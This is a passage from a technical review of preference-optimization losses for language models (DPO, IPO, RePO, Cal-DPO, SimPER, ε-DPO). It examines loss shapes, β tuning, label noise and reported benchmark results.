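Calandriello and colleagues found a gap between IPO and DPO that remained after tuning, but only for one small model trained online. Ablations on larger models can show which part of a loss matters if they change only that part and retune β for both versions, but few do both.

### A loss that stops at a target margin

*RePO* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the logistic function in SimPO with a hinge, or ReLU. Its loss is max(0, γ − M), where M is SimPO's length-normalized margin. The loss uses no reference policy, and γ is its only coefficient.

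The loss equals γ·max(0, 1 − M/γ), which is an ordinary hinge loss with β = 1/γ and a constant factor in front, so choosing γ = 0.4 means choosing β = 2.5. Wu and colleagues present this as removing β, but it is mostly a change of notation.

SimPO weights each pair's update by σ(β(γ − M)), where γ is the target for M. At β = 10 and γ = 0.4, the weight is 0.88 at M = 0.2 and 0.12 at M = 0.6, while RePO's weights at those margins are 1 and 0. As β grows, SimPO's weight curve steepens and converges to RePO's. When Wu and colleagues raised SimPO's β from 1 to 10 with γ fixed, its score rose and levelled off close to RePO's. A large enough β therefore turns this logistic loss into a hinge, but only because γ separately sets the margin at which the weight drops. DPO has no such offset, so raising its β moves the drop to ρ = 0, and training would nearly stop on a pair once its margin was positive.

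RePO gives zero gradient to pairs whose margin exceeds the target γ. This could help because all pairs share the model's weights, and pushing an already separated pair further apart moves the model away from its starting point without correcting any ranking. At γ = 0.4, the share of pairs past the target rose from 48% to 58% between steps 200 and 400 of a 467-step run, so about half the data no longer affected the updates. Quality still rose and then fell as γ increased from 0 to 1, so RePO can also over-optimize, and γ controls this as β does in other losses.

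The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent. The second Llama row uses pairs ranked by a stronger reward model.

| Starting model | DPO | SimPO | RePO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 40.2 | 43.8 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, stronger ranking | 48.2 | 55.6 | 57.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 20.3 | 30.2 | 30.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.4 | 72.4 | 73.6 |

RePO leads SimPO by an average of 1.6 points, with each score based on one training run. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 1.1 points. The search for SimPO's settings may also have missed the best one. The listed search goes up to β = 8, where the largest offset gives a target of only 0.2, while RePO did best with a target of 0.4 or 0.6. Elsewhere, Wu and colleagues say they ran SimPO at β = 10, with a target of 0.4 for Gemma. RePO used the same target for Gemma and led by 1.2 points.

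Their second experiment tests f more directly because it keeps DPO's log-ratio margin. They replaced the logistic function with a hinge in one variant and with a logistic curve that goes flat at the target in another.

| Model and benchmark | Logistic (DPO) | Hinge | Logistic with cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | 48.2 | 50.3 | 50.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, ArenaHard | 35.2 | 38.2 | 37.2 |
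| Gemma 2 9B, AlpacaEval 2 | 70.4 | 73.8 | 71.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ArenaHard | 58.8 | 64.2 | 65.7 |

Both cut-off losses beat DPO in every row, and neither is consistently better than the other. The shape of the loss below the target therefore seems to matter less than whether the loss stops increasing the margin once it reaches the target. An offset alone is unlikely to explain the gain. In *RainbowPO*, Zhao and colleagues added an offset to DPO at its best β, and the score fell steadily as the offset grew.

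However, the tuning was uneven. The search tried three values of β for DPO, the smallest being 0.01, and the list of search ranges omits the hinge version of DPO. A β below 0.01 might have closed some of the gap. The result also conflicts with the slight advantage that Liu and colleagues found for the logistic loss over the hinge on the same margin.

SLiC-HF, which applies a hinge loss to raw log-probabilities, scored 33.9% on the Llama model with the stronger ranking and 65.1% on Gemma. These scores are 16 and 9 points below those of the hinge loss on DPO's margin. As in the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the choice of margin mattered far more than the choice of loss function.

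The cut-off did not reliably protect other abilities. On GSM8K, the first Llama model solved 66.5% of problems after RePO and 49.8% after DPO. With the stronger ranking, DPO solved more, 73.0% against RePO's 69.4%.

### Replacing the logistic function with a square

Zhao and colleagues changed only the link function and ran separate parameter searches for DPO and IPO. They trained Llama 3 8B on its own answers, ranked by a reward model, and used two judges for AlpacaEval 2.

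| Judge and measure | DPO, 1 epoch | Squared, 1 epoch | DPO, 3 epochs | Squared, 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, length-controlled (%) | 37.95 | 34.80 | 41.88 | 39.53 |
| GPT-4, raw (%) | 37.36 | 34.52 | 42.29 | 39.07 |
| Llama 3 70B, length-controlled (%) | 55.46 | 52.67 | 57.78 | 58.13 |
| Llama 3 70B, raw (%) | 54.03 | 50.93 | 57.96 | 56.34 |

The squared loss does worse in seven of the eight comparisons. On average it is 3.0 points behind after one epoch and 1.7 behind after three, although the paper reports the second figure as 1.2. The smaller gap after three epochs is consistent with IPO's greater resistance to over-optimization. However, both losses were still improving, so the experiment ended before the point where that resistance should help most.

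The best coefficients look sensible. DPO did best at β = 0.01 and the squared loss at β = 0.001, which gives a target margin of 500 when the loss is written as (βρ − ½)². Gorbatovski and colleagues arrived at the same target on UltraFeedback. DPO's regularization was strong enough here, unlike in their runs, for the shapes of the two losses to differ. At a margin of 100, the slope of DPO's logistic loss would be 54% of its initial value, and the slope of the squared loss would be 80%.

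Two details weaken the case against the squared loss. Zhao and colleagues built on Hugging Face's library, whose corrected IPO code averages log-probabilities over tokens. If their runs used that code, no margin could come near 500, and they were comparing DPO with an almost linear loss on a different margin. They later reran DPO with the same β and learning rate but a different warm-up, and its length-controlled score rose from 41.9% to 43.7%. That 1.8-point rise is most of the 2.4-point gap between the two losses on the same measure.

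Zhao and colleagues did not test the hinge loss. Dividing DPO's log-ratios by response length raised the same score by 2.4 points, about as much as the squared loss lowered it. It also moved the best β from 0.01 to 10. Researchers who change the margin in an ablation without retuning β could easily draw the wrong conclusion about whether the change helps.

### Adding a calibration term

Pairwise losses allow the preferred response to become less likely, as long as the rejected one falls faster. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, tried to prevent this by giving each response its own target. If u_w and u_l are the log-ratios log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] of the preferred and rejected responses, the added term is

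(u_w − 1/(2β))² + (u_l + 1/(2β))²

Multiplying this out gives ½(ρ − 1/β)² + ½(u_w + u_l)². The first term is IPO's squared loss, and the second penalizes any shift that the two responses share, which no pairwise loss can do. Cal-DPO therefore both changes f and makes the loss partly pointwise.

The calibration term also dominates the loss it modifies. At the β = 0.001 that Xiao and colleagues used, its slope with respect to ρ is −1,000 at the start of training, compared with −0.5 for their logistic term and −0.001 for the hinge in the calibrated SLiC. The calibrated versions of DPO and SLiC should therefore train almost identically. Only IPO's own term, with a slope of −1,000 in its original form, is steep enough to affect training noticeably.

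On Anthropic's dialogue data, Xiao and colleagues report that calibration improved all three methods. They give the results for calibrated IPO and SLiC only in a chart, so the table shows just the uncalibrated methods and Cal-DPO. Each win rate is the average of two comparisons judged by GPT-4, one against the starting model and one against the dataset's preferred responses.

| Method | Summaries (%) | Dialogue (%) |
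|---|---|---|
| DPO | 64.4 | 64.3 |
| IPO | 64.3 | 59.2 |
| SLiC | 62.2 | 61.6 |
| Cal-DPO | 67.5 | 69.1 |

If the added calibration term accounts for most of a calibrated method's performance, the gains from adding it would probably differ between methods. For example, if every calibrated method scored about 69% on dialogue, IPO would gain about 10 points and DPO about 5. The choice of f would then matter less because its effect would be small compared with that of calibration.

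The reasoning results also suggest that the benefit comes from keeping the probability of preferred responses high. On GSM8K, DPO lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 28.1% to 21.8%, while Cal-DPO raised it to 34.9%. SLiC reached 33.7%, and its original form includes a supervised term that can also keep that probability high.

Xiao and colleagues searched five values of β for Cal-DPO and say they tuned the baselines thoroughly. But in the comparison by Gorbatovski and colleagues, Cal-DPO was among the pointwise methods that did worse than DPO on the 8-billion-parameter model.

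### How mislabelled pairs affect each loss

Wrong labels could also make the choice of loss matter. Suppose a rater marks the worse of two summaries as preferred, while the model learns from other pairs to favor the better one. The mislabelled pair's margin becomes negative, and its gradient works against what the model has learned. The table shows the strength of that gradient as a multiple of its value at ρ = 0. The squared loss uses half of DPO's β, so the two match at small margins.

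| DPO's βρ | Logistic | Squared, matched | Hinge | Savage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.1 |
| −5 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 1 | 0.05 |
| −10 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 1 | 0.0004 |

A badly misranked pair has the most influence under the squared loss, because its gradient grows without limit. Early in training, a few wrong labels can therefore dominate a batch. IPO's reputation for being the safer method concerns later training. If the model starts to memorize the wrong labels, the squared loss stops increasing their margins at the target, while the logistic loss keeps increasing them. The squared loss also limits the margins of correctly labelled pairs, so similar mislabelled pairs are less likely to reach a margin of −10 in the first place.

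Random label flips also change the margins that minimize each loss. If a fraction q of labels flips, the probability p that the label favors a given response becomes (1 − q)p + q(1 − p), and 2p − 1 shrinks by the factor 1 − 2q. With 20% of labels flipped, every margin that minimizes IPO's loss falls to 60% of its original size. Given enough labels for each pair, multiplying β by 0.6 restores all of these margins exactly.

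No single β can offset label noise for the logistic loss, because the same noise shrinks some margins more than others. It cuts the margin of a pair with p = 0.6 to 60% of its original value, and that of a pair with p = 0.99 to 29%. The margin that minimizes the hinge loss doesn't change until half the labels are wrong.

An experiment that adds label noise but keeps β fixed would therefore partly measure the effect of regularization. IPO could appear sensitive to noise only because the noise had shrunk its margins, which a lower β would have restored. A fair test would flip a known share of labels, sweep β for each loss at every noise level, and evaluate the models against the true preferences.

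Wu, Zhao, Xiao and their colleagues did not vary the noise in this way in their ablations. The results of Liu and colleagues allow a rough comparison, because they cover both human and reward-model labels, and human labels are usually less consistent. The logistic loss beat the hinge loss by 1.1 points on both tasks with human labels and by 0.5 to 3.6 points with reward-model labels. Human labels did not widen the gap, but the responses in the pairs also differed between the two settings, so this is weak evidence about noise.

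*AMaPO* (Deng, Feng and Lei, 2025) addresses the opposite risk, that DPO corrects wrongly ranked pairs too weakly. The size of DPO's gradient depends on how far the model's preference between the two responses has moved from the reference policy's, not on which response the model now favors. Suppose the reference policy gave the rejected response a log-probability 20 higher than the preferred one's, and training has halved that gap. Then ρ is 10, and at β = 0.1 the gradient has already fallen to 54% of its initial value, although the model still ranks the pair wrongly.

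Deng and colleagues enlarge the gradient for such pairs by giving each one an adaptive margin. This should help with difficult but correctly labelled pairs, but it could also amplify labelling mistakes, because a mislabelled pair can produce the same loss as a difficult one.

### How wide the good range of β is

A sweep must sample β more finely when a loss has a narrower range of good values. A long sweep in tenfold steps always includes a good value if the range is tenfold, but has only about a 48% chance of including one if the range is threefold.

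In *SimPER*, Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) plotted MT-Bench scores against the offset γ in SimPO for several models and found large, unstable changes. They note that MT-Bench separates methods poorly, so some of the instability may be noise. The plots don't vary β in DPO, IPO or SLiC, so they cannot show which of those losses has the widest range.

The SimPER loss has neither coefficient. It is −p_w + p_l, where p_w and p_l are the geometric means of the per-token probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. The gradient with respect to each response's average log-probability is proportional to its p, so the loss pushes a rejected response down less as that response becomes unlikely. The shape of the loss therefore provides some of the restraint that normally comes from β.

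SimPER beat SimPO on AlpacaEval 2 with all four starting models, by 0.9 to 5.7 points. It beat DPO by 7 to 11 points, but the paper's DPO, IPO and SLiC scores exactly match those in the SimPO paper, so they are not new evidence about those losses. Similarly, the DPO and IPO scores in *RePO* for the first Llama model and Mistral match those in *AlphaDPO*, so they should not be counted as new evidence either. SimPER still needs tuning, since Xiao and colleagues tried four learning rates for it.

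The sweeps over β give conflicting results for IPO. It was less sensitive to β than DPO in the offline runs by Agarwal and colleagues, but more sensitive to large values in the online runs by Calandriello and colleagues. Both studies tested the two losses at the same nominal β values, so neither shows that one loss is generally easier to tune.

A better measure would be the ratio of the largest to the smallest β that scores within, say, one point of the peak, since a ratio does not depend on how each paper scales its coefficient. This ratio would still depend on the learning rate and on when training stops. Evaluating checkpoints should make more values of β usable under any loss, because training time can partly substitute for β.

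### A separate β for each pair

Even a perfect sweep finds only the best single β. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* presents ε-DPO, which keeps the logistic loss but adjusts β for each pair during training.

The method sets β for each pair by estimating how the model would rank the pair if β were slightly different. Moving the model's next-token scores a little further from the reference policy's approximates training with a lower β, and moving them a little closer approximates a higher one. If log π(y_w) − log π(y_l) increases steadily as β is lowered, the pair gets the lower β, and if it decreases steadily, the pair gets the higher one. The average β over the batch then becomes the baseline for the next step. DPO already computes all the scores this requires, so the method needs no extra passes through either model.

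Let K_w be the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions, summed over the positions in the preferred response, and let K_l be the same sum for the rejected response. For small adjustments, ε-DPO lowers β when ρ exceeds K_w − K_l and raises it when ρ is smaller. If K_w and K_l are similar, regularization becomes weaker for pairs that the model has learned to rank better and stronger for pairs that have moved the wrong way.

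If β can vary between pairs, tuning β is no longer clearly separate from choosing f, because a per-pair β can change the relative sizes of the margins, which a global β cannot. For example, DPO would converge to IPO's margins if its β were 2.0 times IPO's on pairs with 60% agreement and 4.7 times IPO's on pairs with 99% agreement.

The ε-DPO paper describes the method's trade-off between KL divergence and performance as more efficient than that of TR-DPO, which periodically replaces the reference policy with the current model. ε-DPO's best score also beat DPO's at every fixed β tested, so the logistic loss can achieve more than it does with a tuned global β.

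ε-DPO's gain may not come from treating pairs differently, though. Each batch's average β carries into the next step, so β can also drift over time. If every pair's β were lowered by 1% at each step, β would fall by a factor of 2.7 in 100 steps. Wu and colleagues found that lowering RePO's γ from 1.0 to 0.2 during training worked better than a fixed value, so a schedule alone can help. In hinge notation, that change raises β from 1 to 5. Giving every pair in a batch the average β that ε-DPO computes would show how much of its gain comes from the schedule.
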